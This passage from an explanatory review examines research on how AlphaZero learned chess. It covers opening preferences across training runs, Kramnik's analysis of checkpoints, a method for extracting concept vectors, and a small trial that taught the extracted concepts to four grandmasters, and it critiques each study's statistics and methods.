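| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| First run, after 1 million steps | 2.76 | 6.8 |
| Second run | 2.81 | 7.0 |
| Third run | 3.02 | 8.1 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

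The early human games nearly all began with 1. e4. Players later took up 1. d4, and then 1. c4 and 1. Nf3. AlphaZero started out playing every opening move and later discarded most of them. McGrath and colleagues describe these as two different paths to mastery and say the reason for the difference is unclear.

Part of the difference comes from the starting points. A network with random weights gives all moves roughly the same probability, which is the highest entropy possible, so training could only reduce it. The researchers note that the human record mostly shows the shared knowledge of fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's history includes its games as a beginner. A human record that included the first games of people who had just learned the rules might also show play narrowing before it widened.

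Even after training, the networks spread their first moves more widely than modern masters do. The two figures again measure slightly different things, because the human figure describes a population of players and AlphaZero's describes one network. If half of all players always opened with 1. e4 and the other half always with 1. d4, the human entropy would be 1 bit, although no single player ever varied.

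AlphaZero's training also encourages variety, so some of the remaining probability on minor openings may reflect the noise the program adds during self-play rather than a favourable evaluation of them. McGrath and colleagues similarly caution against making too much of the networks' late preference for 1. d4, because the training games are quick and include deliberate randomness.

### The rapid appearance of familiar openings

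For about the first 25,000 training steps, the prior over opening moves stays close to uniform. Between then and about step 60,000, the network learns much of what a chess player would recognize as basic opening play. The prior probabilities of 1. e4 and 1. d4 both rise quickly, and 1. e4 goes from one move among many to a standard choice within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training.

Black's replies to 1. e4 change in the same period. The four most familiar, 1…c5, 1…c6, 1…e5 and 1…e6, together start with 20% of the probability, as any 4 of the 20 moves would, and end up with 80%. After 1. e4 e5, the network briefly favours both 2. d4 and 2. Nf3, then settles on 2. Nf3, which human players also regard as the main move.

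McGrath and colleagues caution in the preprint that the timing depends on the training settings, so the step numbers describe these runs rather than how long learning chess takes in general. The order of events is more likely to carry over to other settings. The researchers propose that the network first learns what the pieces are worth, then acquires basic opening knowledge in a short burst, and then refines that knowledge over hundreds of thousands of steps.

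The burst comes at about the time many concepts become predictable from the activations. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may by then "understand" the concepts it needs to recognize good openings. The way AlphaZero trains makes it plausible that the network needs some grasp of material before it can form sensible preferences among openings. The prior learns from the search, and the search can separate good moves from bad ones only if the network's values are informative.

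The link between particular concepts and particular openings is less certain. Around step 32,000 the network is improving at almost everything, so any two measures of its chess ability are likely to rise together. The timing would look the same whether learning about mobility helped the network discover 1. e4 or both followed from better training games. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to prevent a network from learning one concept and see whether the openings still appeared.

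### Four runs and the Berlin defence

In the Ruy Lopez, AlphaZero's preferred reply varied between training runs. Two of the four fully trained networks strongly preferred the Berlin defence, 3…Nf6, and the other two preferred 3…a6 about as strongly. None of the four gave 3…Bc5 more than 1.3%.

According to Doggers, human players considered the Berlin somewhat passive until Kramnik used it successfully against Garry Kasparov in their 2000 world championship match. One AlphaZero run adopted it after about 100,000 training steps and kept it.

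McGrath and colleagues take the split as support for the current human opinion that neither reply is clearly better. This is reasonable up to a point, since a large difference in quality would probably have led all four runs to the same reply. But each network strongly favors one of the two, which is surprising in a program that spreads its first moves so widely.

The training loop may explain this. The prior guides the search and is then trained on its results, so when two moves have nearly the same value, a small early lead for one of them can keep growing. The lead might come from the random starting weights or from the results of a few early games. If so, a prior of 92.8% does not mean that 3…Nf6 has a much higher value in the network's evaluation. The loop could also preserve a slightly worse move, so the split is only modest evidence that the two replies are equally good.

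The four networks' average probability is 49% for 3…Nf6 and 45% for 3…a6, which is quite different from any single network's preferences and about what one might expect from a population of players who consider the moves equal. A researcher who had trained only one network could have reported, accurately for that network, that AlphaZero favours the Berlin or that it rejects it.

Four runs are also too few to show how often each preference arises. Doggers writes that half of the versions prefer each move, which is true of these four. But even if only one run in five ended up with the Berlin, exactly two runs in a set of four would do so about 15% of the time.

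Other results vary much less. The three first-move entropies lie within 0.26 bits of each other, and the probe plots look similar in both of the runs compared. Broad measures, which add up many choices, seem fairly stable, while the choice between two good moves can differ from run to run. Nenad Tomašev, another author, told Doggers that retraining AlphaZero is like a Petri dish for studying whether chess theory had to develop as it did. He said that the runs agree to some extent, but that this stability is "by no means absolute."

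A claim about AlphaZero's preference for a specific opening therefore applies to one set of weights, and extending it to the training method would require repeated training runs. The same caution applies to findings from a single run, including Kramnik's assessment.

### Kramnik's reading of the games

McGrath and colleagues took four checkpoints from a single training run, saved after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps, and generated 100 games between each checkpoint and the next. Kramnik analysed the games before seeing the study's other results, and described how the later player differed from the earlier one.

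The 32,000-step version won all 100 games against the 16,000-step version. Kramnik found that the weaker version evaluated material only crudely and misjudged it in complicated positions. It lost because it entered exchanges in which it lost pieces. The stronger version evaluated material well.

In the next pairing, the 64,000-step version played the 32,000-step version, winning 79 games, drawing 20 and losing 1. Kramnik thought the main difference was king safety, especially in positions where the two sides had different kinds of material. The earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimated its own attacks. He also thought the later version was somewhat better at everything.

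Attack and defence were again the main theme in the last pairing. The 128,000-step version evaluated much more accurately which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended well, and won with the extra material. Kramnik saw less difference between the two versions in endgames and in positional play, which involves gradually improving pieces and pawn structure.

The PNAS article misprints the score of this last match as 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which adds up to only 80 games. The correct number of draws is most likely 40, which would bring the total to 100 games and the score to 72%. That is close to the results of separate matches between the same two checkpoints, described below.

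Kramnik's account agrees well with the value regression, in which material gained weight early and king safety and mobility later. He formed his judgement without seeing those results. He also described things that the probes did not capture, such as the difference between noticing an attack and knowing whether it will succeed.

It is still one expert's interpretation. He would have known from the results which player was stronger, and it is easy to find reasons for a win once the winner is known. A second grandmaster might have picked out other themes from the same games. An independent check would need several experts to describe the differences without seeing each other's answers.

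Kramnik was a co-author of the study and had worked with DeepMind before on chess variants. He had also popularised the Berlin defence, the paper's most detailed example of an opening. These connections don't make his analysis wrong, and few people are better qualified to read such games, but his assessment is part of DeepMind's own evidence and does not confirm it from outside.

### Tactics before positional skill?

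Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional skill. Tactics are short sequences of forcing moves, such as captures and checks, that win material or give mate. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues examined his idea with further matches that started from two sets of openings. The tactical set included the Najdorf variation and the King's Indian, which tend to produce sharp attacks. The positional set included the Berlin and the Queen's Gambit Declined, which usually lead to quieter games.

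They expressed the results as differences on the Elo scale, where a player who scores a share s of the points is ahead by 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)). Turning the formula round gives the score that corresponds to each lead:

| Checkpoints | Openings | Lead of the later checkpoint | Corresponding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | Tactical | 365 Elo | 89.1% |
| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | Positional | 343 Elo | 87.8% |
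| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | Tactical | 152 Elo | 70.6% |
| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | Positional | 123 Elo | 67.0% |

In both pairings, the later checkpoint had gained more in the tactical openings, as one would expect if tactical skill were growing faster at this stage. The researchers call the evidence circumstantial and say that the order in which AlphaZero acquires skills needs further study.

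The differences are small. In the first pairing, the two sets of openings are 22 Elo apart, or 1.3 percentage points. If results varied as much as in the games Kramnik read, researchers would need about 2,300 games from each set for that gap to exceed twice its standard error. The 3.6-point gap in the second pairing would require about 600 from each.

Even if the scores were measured precisely, draws could explain the difference between them. Quiet openings often lead to more draws, which pull the stronger player's score towards 50%. The later checkpoint could therefore have improved equally in both kinds of position and still have shown a smaller lead in the Berlin than in the Najdorf. The choice of opening also doesn't isolate a skill, since a quiet game can end with a tactical blunder and a sharp one can turn into a long endgame.

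The claim that tactical skill develops before positional skill also requires a later period in which positional skill catches up, and these matches do not show one. The advantage of the tactical openings was slightly larger in the second pairing than in the first, and Kramnik saw little positional difference between the last two checkpoints. Positional skill may have caught up later, since the last checkpoint he studied was only 13% of the way through a full training run. One result from the value regression suggests the opposite order, because space, which chess players usually count as a positional idea, gained a detectable weight before king safety or threats did.

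The matches are therefore compatible with "tactics before positional skill" but are weak evidence for it. A reader in the LessWrong discussion suggested that puzzles would be a more direct test, because if AlphaZero learns concepts in steps, its success on certain types of puzzle should jump as it learns each concept. Researchers could give every checkpoint a set of tactical puzzles and a set of positional ones, and compare when the network begins to solve each kind.

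## Extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues had called for new ways of discovering concepts in AlphaZero's later layers. Schut and colleagues developed one that needs no list of human concepts. They start with choices AlphaZero made between lines of play and search for directions in the network's activations that are associated with those choices. Two filters, one for usefulness and one for novelty, then discard most of the directions.

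The researchers define a concept as a "unit of knowledge", which must help someone solve a task and should contain nothing irrelevant. They represent each concept as a vector v with one number for every activation in a layer. As with a probe, a weighted sum of the activations z, written v·z, scores how strongly a position shows the concept. The researchers accept that they will miss concepts that a weighted sum cannot detect.

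The main text of the PNAS article, the version of record, leaves out many settings that the preprint gives, including the number of positions and the length of the lines.

### Choosing the positions

Human players probably know the ideas that AlphaZero learned early, so the researchers looked for ideas it learned late by comparing two versions of the network. According to the preprint by Schut and colleagues, the weaker version was a checkpoint saved after 512,000 training steps, and it was 75 Elo points behind the stronger one. The two were fairly close in strength, since a 75-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 61%.

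The researchers kept the positions from AlphaZero's games where the two networks gave their highest probability to different moves. They found 3,974 such positions in 1,308 games, about three per game.

In the PNAS article, Schut and colleagues describe concepts from the final stages of training as complex "by construction," but this is an assumption about the positions. Two versions of a network can also disagree because they choose differently between equally good moves, as the four training runs did in the Ruy Lopez, or because the later version has learned to apply an old idea more accurately.

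### Comparing lines from the search tree

Most of the concepts in the earlier study were static, meaning that one position is enough to show them. Schut and colleagues wanted dynamic concepts, which appear over a sequence of positions and can explain a plan. Schut's 2025 Oxford doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, illustrates the difference with a car. The car's presence on a highway is a static concept, while its acceleration is a dynamic one.

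To find plans, the researchers ran a search from each selected position and took the line with the best move for each side, according to the search's value estimates. They call such a line a rollout. In the preprint, it is 5 or 10 moves long, counting each side's moves separately. They then took inferior lines, with a lower value or fewer visits, from the same search tree.

Schut and colleagues distinguish three reasons why AlphaZero might prefer one line to another:

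- **Active planning.** The preferred line increases something desirable, such as the activity of the pieces.
- **Prophylactic planning.** The preferred line avoids something that the inferior line allows, such as the loss of a piece.
- **Chance.** The lines are about equally good, and the search happened to settle on one of them.

To exclude the third case, they ignored pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts. The preprint sets the thresholds at 0.20 for value, on a scale from −1 to +1, and 10% for visits. This should also remove many positions where the two networks preferred different but equally good moves.

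An inferior line can branch off from the preferred line at the starting position or a few moves later. Using several branching points gives more comparisons, which the researchers hoped would reduce noise and make one vector less likely to mix several concepts.

### The optimization problem

The researchers ran every position in these lines through the network and recorded the activations of one layer. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ the activations after t moves of an inferior line that branches off at move j. For active planning, Schut and colleagues print this problem:

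minimize ‖v‖₁

subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all t ≤ T and all j ≤ T − 5

T is the length of the lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the L1 norm of v, the same kind of penalty used for the probes. Minimizing it pushes most of the numbers in v to zero, which the researchers do to try to keep irrelevant information out of the concept. The inequalities require the preferred line to score at least as high as the inferior one at every step. If a concept matters only to one player, the researchers apply the inequalities at every second step.

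For prophylactic planning, the researchers reverse the inequalities. This changes only the sign of the solution, because if v satisfies the original inequalities, −v satisfies the reversed ones and has the same norm. The optimization therefore can't be used to determine whether AlphaZero is playing for one thing or avoiding its opposite, so someone has to decide that from the positions.

As printed, the problem has a trivial solution in which every number in v is zero. Both sides of each inequality are then zero, so all the inequalities hold. The norm is also zero, the smallest possible value, so a solver that followed the formula exactly would return the zero vector.

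The usual remedy is to require the preferred line to score higher by a fixed margin, such as 1. Another is to fix the length of v. The PNAS main text includes neither. In the appendix to the preprint, Schut and colleagues say they used cvxpy, a Python library for convex optimization, but again state no margin or normalization. Schut's thesis gives the same inequalities. The researchers must have added some such condition, since they obtained nonzero vectors. The article refers readers to the PNAS supplement for other settings, and the condition may be specified there.

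A small example with three activations and a margin of 1 shows how the corrected problem works. Suppose that subtracting the inferior line's activations from the preferred line's gives (2, 0, −1) at one step and (1, −0.5, 0) at the next. The problem becomes

minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃|

subject to 2v₁ − v₃ ≥ 1 and v₁ − 0.5v₂ ≥ 1

The answer is v = (1, 0, 0). It scores the preferred line higher by 2 at the first step and by 1 at the second, and its norm is 1. Every other vector that satisfies the inequalities has a larger norm. The second inequality can be satisfied by making v₁ larger or v₂ more negative, but v₂ counts only half as much, so it has to change twice as much for the same effect. The third activation does not appear in that inequality.

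With a margin of 2, the answer would be (2, 0, 0), which points in the same direction, so the size of the margin does not matter as long as it is the same everywhere. Other choices could change the direction, such as fixing the length of v or letting the solver violate some inequalities with a penalty. Even someone with AlphaZero's weights would need to know which choices the researchers made to recompute the concept vectors.

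### Why many vectors fit

The example has other solutions besides the sparsest one, (1, 0, 0). The vector (0, −2, −1) also scores the preferred line higher by 1 at both steps. It has a norm of 3 and does not use the first activation, which is the only one that (1, 0, 0) uses. If the first activation tracked space and the others tracked king safety, the same choice could be explained entirely by space or entirely by king safety, depending on the vector.

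The real problem is far less constrained. The last layer of the network's body has 16,384 activations, but lines of 10 moves, with one inferior line from each possible branching point, give at most 45 useful inequalities, because each inferior line contains the same positions as the better line until they separate. Lines of 5 moves give 5.

With so few inequalities, a solution almost always exists. If none of the 45 differences is a weighted sum of the others, a vector exists for any set of scores assigned to them. A vector would fit even if the preferred and inferior lines were swapped at random, so its existence is no evidence of a concept.

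Sparsity narrows the choice because there is always a best solution with no more non-zero numbers than inequalities, which here means at most 45 of the 16,384. But even the sparsest solution may reflect a chance feature of one position. Schut and colleagues say that many of the vectors represent known concepts or apply to only a single position.

A vector might also represent something too general. AlphaZero chooses lines that lead to better positions, and the network's last layers must encode how good a position is because the value head computes its evaluation from them. A vector that measured only how good the position is for the player to move could satisfy many of the inequalities, especially when they cover only one player's turns. It would separate good plans from bad ones without identifying what makes them good.

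### Testing the method on labelled concepts

To find out whether the optimization can recover real concepts, the researchers first applied it to concepts that people had already labelled. In the thesis, Schut lists four sets of these:

| Concepts | Type | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of particular pieces | Static | Low |
| Stockfish's evaluation terms | Static | Varies |
| Strategic Test Suite | Dynamic | Medium |
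| Openings | Dynamic | Varies |

The Strategic Test Suite is a collection of chess puzzles grouped by theme, such as recapturing a piece. For a static concept, the method compares positions that contain the concept with positions that do not, and requires every position in the first group to score at least as high as every position in the second. The researchers fitted the vector on some of the positions and measured how often this condition held for the rest.

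The preprint reports the accuracy for each dataset and how it depends on the number of examples. In the PNAS main text, Schut and colleagues report only the conclusion that the method finds high-quality vectors and needs little data. Accuracy percentages for static and dynamic concepts are not directly comparable, because a random vector satisfies a single comparison half the time but satisfies all the comparisons along a line of play less often.

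These tests are also easier than the search for new concepts. A hundred positions with a labelled concept and a hundred without it provide 10,000 inequalities, and the examples are already known to have something in common. The published problem for a new concept uses one preferred line, and nobody knows in advance whether any concept connects it to other positions. Good results on the labelled sets show that the method can find a direction for a known concept, but not how often a vector fitted to one search tree represents anything.

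In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect play, using a method called amplification on positions from the Strategic Test Suite. They shifted a layer's activations in the direction of a concept vector and let the remaining layers compute the move probabilities. If the network uses that direction to apply the concept, a shift of the right size should make it choose the solution more often.

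Unlike a probe, amplification changes the network's computation, so it can test whether the network uses a direction. But the altered activations may be unlike any from training, so a fair test needs a comparison with random directions of the same length. This comparison can show whether the change in play depends on the concept or only on the size of the disturbance.

The PNAS main text does not include the amplification experiment, the part of the study that most directly examined cause and effect. That experiment tested strategic themes that people had labelled, so its success would support the method in general, but each new concept vector would still need its own test.

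### Choosing the layers

The researchers then chose where in the network to look for new concepts. They reasoned that a layer was promising if AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations there than human games did. They measured this variety by rank.

Suppose the activations of many positions form a table, with one row per position. The rank is the number of independent directions needed to build all the rows. The rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 2, since the third is the sum of the other two. Schut and colleagues treat the rank informally as a stand-in for the number of concepts in the games. They used 17,184 positions, more than the number of activations in any of the layers, so that the size of the sample would not limit the result:

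| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 (end of the body) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 (value head) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 (value head) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 (policy head) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have a rank 412 higher than grandmasters' games in layer 19, a difference of about 5%. In layer 23, the rank is 227 higher. The researchers therefore searched these two layers. They consider the higher ranks evidence that AlphaZero's games contain features that human games lack.

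One objection is that AlphaZero's games might simply contain more varied positions. The researchers respond that the human games have the slightly higher rank at the input. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a chess position has only 736 possible combinations of a piece and a square (pawns cannot stand on the first or last row of the board), and both samples have input ranks close to that number. The input ranks could hardly have differed much even if one sample had been far more varied.

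The ranks also don't show how much the directions from AlphaZero's games overlap with those from human games, or whether human games have directions that are missing from AlphaZero's. A layer with 16,384 dimensions has room for AlphaZero's 8,269 directions and the 7,857 from human games not to overlap at all, though they probably overlap a great deal.

Moreover, the network learned from AlphaZero's own games, so its training favored finer distinctions among positions from those games than among positions from grandmasters' games. A higher rank could reflect this familiarity as well as superior knowledge. Running both sets of games through a network trained on human play would help separate the two explanations.

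### The teachability filter

A useful concept should apply to more than the position it came from. To check for this, the researchers looked for prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector scores AlphaZero's preferred line at least as high as an inferior one at every step. They then tested whether a weaker network could learn how to play in some of these prototypes by studying the others.

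Finding prototypes does not by itself show that a vector is meaningful. If each of five comparisons had an even chance of going the right way, a meaningless vector would pass all five in 1 of 32 positions, or 125 out of 4,000. The comparisons within a line are related, so the real number could be higher.

The weaker network, or student, was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues wanted one that could play chess but did not know the concept. They chose the latest checkpoint whose top move agreed with the teacher's in fewer than 20% of the test positions:

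overlap = (number of test positions where student and teacher have the same top move) / (number of test positions)

They divided the prototypes at random into training and test positions, and trained the student to match the teacher's move probabilities on the training set. For each position x, the loss is

KL(πₜ(x), πₛ(x)) = Σ πₜ(m|x) · log(πₜ(m|x) / πₛ(m|x))

where πₜ and πₛ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to each move m. The loss is zero when the two networks agree exactly. Suppose there are two moves, and the teacher gives them 80% and 20% while the student gives them 20% and 80%. The loss is then 0.8 × log 4 + 0.2 × log 0.25 ≈ 0.83. Training reduces this number over the whole set, and the researchers then measure the overlap on the test prototypes.

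A weak network would learn something from almost any training by a much stronger one, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They tested both groups on concept prototypes and on random positions. In the plotted results, students trained on prototypes learned the concept positions faster than the other group. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they performed as well as AlphaZero had after between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play.

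The students trained on prototypes also did better on the random positions. If the prototypes taught only one concept, most of the benefit should appear in positions that call for it. The wider improvement suggests that prototypes are good training material in general, perhaps because they contain a clear difference between a strong plan and a weak one. A useful control would be to train students on positions with equally clear differences but no shared concept vector.

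The results in the PNAS article come from a student saved after 16,000 steps. In McGrath and colleagues' study, Kramnik had found that a version of AlphaZero at that stage evaluated material only crudely. If the student was similar, it still had a lot of ordinary chess to learn, so it might have matched the teacher's moves more often without learning anything humans do not know.

AlphaZero probably learned much of what the student picked up before the 512,000-step checkpoint that the researchers had used to find late-learned ideas. The student was the latest checkpoint that agreed with the teacher in less than 20% of the positions, so every later checkpoint they considered already agreed in at least 20%. AlphaZero itself reached the trained student's level within about 250,000 steps. The concept may have a harder part that AlphaZero learned late, but these curves do not show the student learning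 it.

This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the rule for choosing a student, but they do not say how many vectors failed because no checkpoint met the 20% limit and how many failed because the student learned too little. The difference matters because a vector without a suitable student might still represent a concept that AlphaZero learned very early, while one whose student did not improve might not represent a concept at all.

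### The novelty filter

The remaining vectors were useful for teaching another network, but they could still represent familiar ideas. The researchers tried to exclude any that did by comparing each vector with activations from human games and from AlphaZero's games.

They used singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds a set of perpendicular directions in a table of data and orders them by how much of the data they account for. Let uʰ₁, uʰ₂, … be the directions for human games and uᵃ₁, uᵃ₂, … those for AlphaZero's games. The novelty score of v, using the first k directions from each set, is

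novelty = min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢuʰᵢ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵃᵢ‖²

The first term is the part of v that the best combination of human directions cannot reproduce, and the second is the same for AlphaZero's directions. A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduce the concept more closely than the human directions do.

For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and k = 1, with the human direction (1, 0, 0) and the AlphaZero direction (0, 1, 0). The best human reconstruction is (0.6, 0, 0), which leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64. The best AlphaZero reconstruction is (0, 0.8, 0), with an error of 0.6² = 0.36. The novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

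The printed notation has a small inconsistency. Schut and colleagues put positions in the rows of the table and take the directions from the matrix conventionally called U in the decomposition. Each column of U would then have one number per position, but a concept vector has one number per activation, so the subtraction would be impossible. Their description makes clear that they mean the directions spanned by the rows, which are conventionally in V.

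The researchers used the same k for both sets, because using all the directions would favour AlphaZero's games, which have the higher rank. They tried various values of k and kept a vector only if its score was positive at every value. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the teachability filter. Of every 1,000 original vectors, about 24 passed the teachability filter and 17 or 18 passed both filters.

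Nearly three quarters of the vectors passed the novelty filter, perhaps partly because of how they were found. The researchers compared positions from AlphaZero's searches, starting from AlphaZero's games. Vectors fitted to one collection of activations may be easier to reconstruct from that collection, whether or not they represent anything new. The rule also sets no minimum score, so a vector can pass with a small but consistent advantage.

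One could check the filter by applying it to concepts that people certainly know, such as Stockfish's terms or the themes of the Strategic Test Suite. If many of the vectors for these concepts also had positive scores for every k, the filter would not be a good test of novelty. The PNAS main text does not report such a check.

### Absent from human games or unknown to humans?

In the abstract on their Oxford group's website, Schut and colleagues describe the filter as testing whether a concept contains information "not present in human chess games." The calculation tests only whether the concept vector is harder to reconstruct from the activations AlphaZero's network produces on a sample of positions from human games.

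A concept could meet this condition and still be well known. Games record only the moves played, so an idea that grandmasters understand may rarely appear in them because opponents prevent it or players consider it too risky. A player who knows about long-term queen sacrifices, for example, may go years without making one. The leading directions describe the most common patterns in the activations, so a rare but familiar idea might add little to them.

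The filter could also make the opposite error and reject a concept that human players don't know. Positions suited to the concept might occur often in human games without the players understanding what they offer. The network could still produce the relevant activations for those positions, and the filter would then reject the concept as familiar.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective. They argue that a complex concept can be closely related to known ones, such as a material sacrifice or a long-term structural weakness, and still be new in how it applies to particular arrangements of pieces. Describing a concept in words would also make it resemble existing ideas, and their method provides no description. They chose a numerical measure to avoid these difficulties. Its results are reproducible, but it only compares two sets of activations.

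Their definition of superhuman knowledge is also broad, since it includes new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge. An unusual combination of familiar ideas can therefore count as a discovery, though a stricter definition might treat it only as very strong play.

A chess blogger suggests another explanation for why AlphaZero and human players choose different moves in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess. The blogger argues that people often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject the move because they miss a critical reply several moves later. AlphaZero's advantage would then be in calculation. This objection applies particularly to dynamic concepts, because the researchers found them using a search that had examined many continuations.

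Researchers would need evidence about what people already know to show that a concept is unknown. They could search books and annotated games for similar positions, or ask strong players who had not seen AlphaZero's solutions to explain the plan. Schut and colleagues tested four grandmasters on the prototypes, measuring whether they found AlphaZero's moves before and after instruction.

### Linking new concepts to known ones

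A concept vector is a list of thousands of numbers and has no name. To help interpret the new vectors, the researchers built a graph that links them to known concepts from Stockfish and the Strategic Test Suite. The weight of each link depends on how strongly the two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The links are directed, so the weight from a new concept to a known one, such as "space", can differ from the weight in the other direction.

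Schut and colleagues describe one new concept in detail. It has a positive link to White's space, which fits their reading that AlphaZero's plan in these positions gains space. The link from space back to the concept is negative, and they suggest this is because a player with little space is more likely to plan to gain it. The concept also has positive links in both directions with recapturing a piece, and they propose that the plan may be to win back material later in the line.

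These explanations are plausible, but the researchers came up with them after seeing the links. If the link from space had been positive, they could just as easily have said that players with more space have more freedom to carry out the plan. A stronger test would be to predict from the graph which new positions will show the concept and check the prediction against AlphaZero's search.

The graph is also dense. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues report that 29% of possible links are present, so a new concept will usually be connected to several known ones, and some of those links are likely to fit a reasonable chess explanation. The weights help identify the most important links, but a strong link to space does not make a concept the same as space, and the graph cannot show what part of a concept the known ones leave unexplained.

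## Teaching the extracted concepts to four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues had already used prototypes to teach a weaker neural network. To find out whether people could also learn from prototypes, they recruited four of the world's best chess players. The players studied example positions with AlphaZero's continuations, much as chess students work through sets of puzzles on one theme. The researchers did not try to explain the concepts in words, because the graph gave only a rough idea of each new concept.

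### The four players

Schut and colleagues name the participants in their preprint as Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh. Hou is a former women's world champion. Vachier-Lagrave has won the world title in blitz, a fast form of chess, and Gukesh became world champion in December 2024, after the preprint appeared. The researchers did not report which player got which score.

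The researchers wanted players of this level because they suspected that only experts at the limit of human chess knowledge could learn ideas beyond it. Few people qualify, which kept the trial small. Kramnik knew AlphaZero well, since he had analysed games between its checkpoints for the earlier study. His experience could have raised his score in the first test or made AlphaZero's lines easier for him to follow, but nobody can check this because the results are anonymous.

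### Puzzles, phases and marking

Each puzzle was a prototype of one of the new concepts, and AlphaZero's chosen move was the solution. Three players received puzzles for three concepts each, and one player received puzzles for four. No two players shared a concept, so the trial covered 13. Schut and colleagues did not know in advance which concepts people could learn, so they chose to try many. They randomly divided the puzzles between the tests before and after teaching.

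The trial had three phases, which the players completed at home:

1. For two hours, the players tried to solve four puzzles per concept and summarized their reasoning.
2. For one hour, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best lines from its search.
3. For another two hours, they tried to solve new puzzles, again four per concept.

A player with 12 puzzles in each phase averaged ten minutes per puzzle in the tests and five minutes per solution in between. This is not much time for positions the grandmasters called "very complicated". The researchers think unlimited time might have produced deeper insights.

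The researchers report that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this total counts the puzzles in the study phase twice, so each player saw 24 to 32 different positions. The researchers never told the players which puzzles belonged to the same concept.

A player had to choose AlphaZero's move to get credit for a puzzle. According to the preprint by Schut and colleagues, the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. This rule guards against lucky guesses, but it makes the scores depend on judgement. Two people could disagree about whether a short note contains the right idea, especially when the researchers find the concepts hard to describe. A marker who knew that an answer came from the final test might also read it more generously. Independent markers who did not know which phase each answer came from would have removed that possibility.

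### The scores

The preprint gives the scores as percentages, and the PNAS article gives the number of puzzles solved:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +5 puzzles |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +1 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +11 |

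The last player's reported result is inconsistent. The preprint gives a final score of 44%, and the PNAS article gives an improvement of 6 percentage points. Both figures fit 7 out of 16 puzzles, but not 7 out of the reported 15. Either the 15 is a misprint, or the researchers left out one puzzle without recalculating the percentage.

The tests were so short that one more correct answer raises a score by 8.3 percentage points on a test of 12 puzzles and by 6.3 on a test of 16. Grandmaster 4 improved by one puzzle, and Grandmaster 1 accounts for 5 of the 11 additional correct answers.

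Fisher's exact test gives a rough idea of how easily chance could produce the combined result. If teaching had no effect and the 37 correct answers fell at random among the 103 puzzles, a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur with a probability of about 0.024. The probability rises to 0.040 if the last score was really 7 of 16, and to 0.17 without Grandmaster 1, well above the usual limit of 0.05 for statistical significance.

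The test also assumes that the 103 answers are independent, although they came from only four people and from puzzles grouped by concept. Tiredness during the final test, or a concept with easy puzzles, would affect several of a player's answers at once. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger than these figures suggest.

Schut and colleagues analysed the results by concept instead. The players solved more puzzles after teaching than before on eight concepts, the same number on three, and fewer on two. On average, they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. The researchers give a standard error of 0.12, a measure of how much the average would vary by chance, and call the improvement statistically significant.

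This standard error is inconsistent with the other numbers. The 13 changes must total 11 puzzles, with eight increases and two decreases. The smallest standard error possible under these conditions is 0.32, which comes from five changes of +2, three of +1, three of 0 and two of −1. The average improvement is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not 7 as the printed figure implies. A sign test, which considers only whether each change was up or down, gives a probability of 0.11 for a split at least as uneven as eight to two.

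Elsewhere in the same article, Schut and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the results "should only be seen as a proof of concept" and that statistical conclusions require a larger study. They also call the trial preliminary and small in scale in the abstract on their Oxford group's website. The numbers support this description better than the claim of statistical significance.

### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

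One puzzle from the first test shows what the players had to find. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, which develops the bishop to a square where it helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5 instead. If Black attacks the bishop with 9…h6, it retreats to e3, and the position is the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

The extra pawn move weakens the squares around Black's king, though it seems to help Black. In AlphaZero's main line, whether White can sacrifice the queen depends on this weakness.

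Once the bishop is back on e3, Black castles. White exchanges knights on d4 and captures a pawn there with the queen. Black replies 12…Ng4, opening a bishop's attack on the queen. White ignores the threat and captures the knight with a pawn, Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better in this position, but would be lost if the pawn were still on h7.

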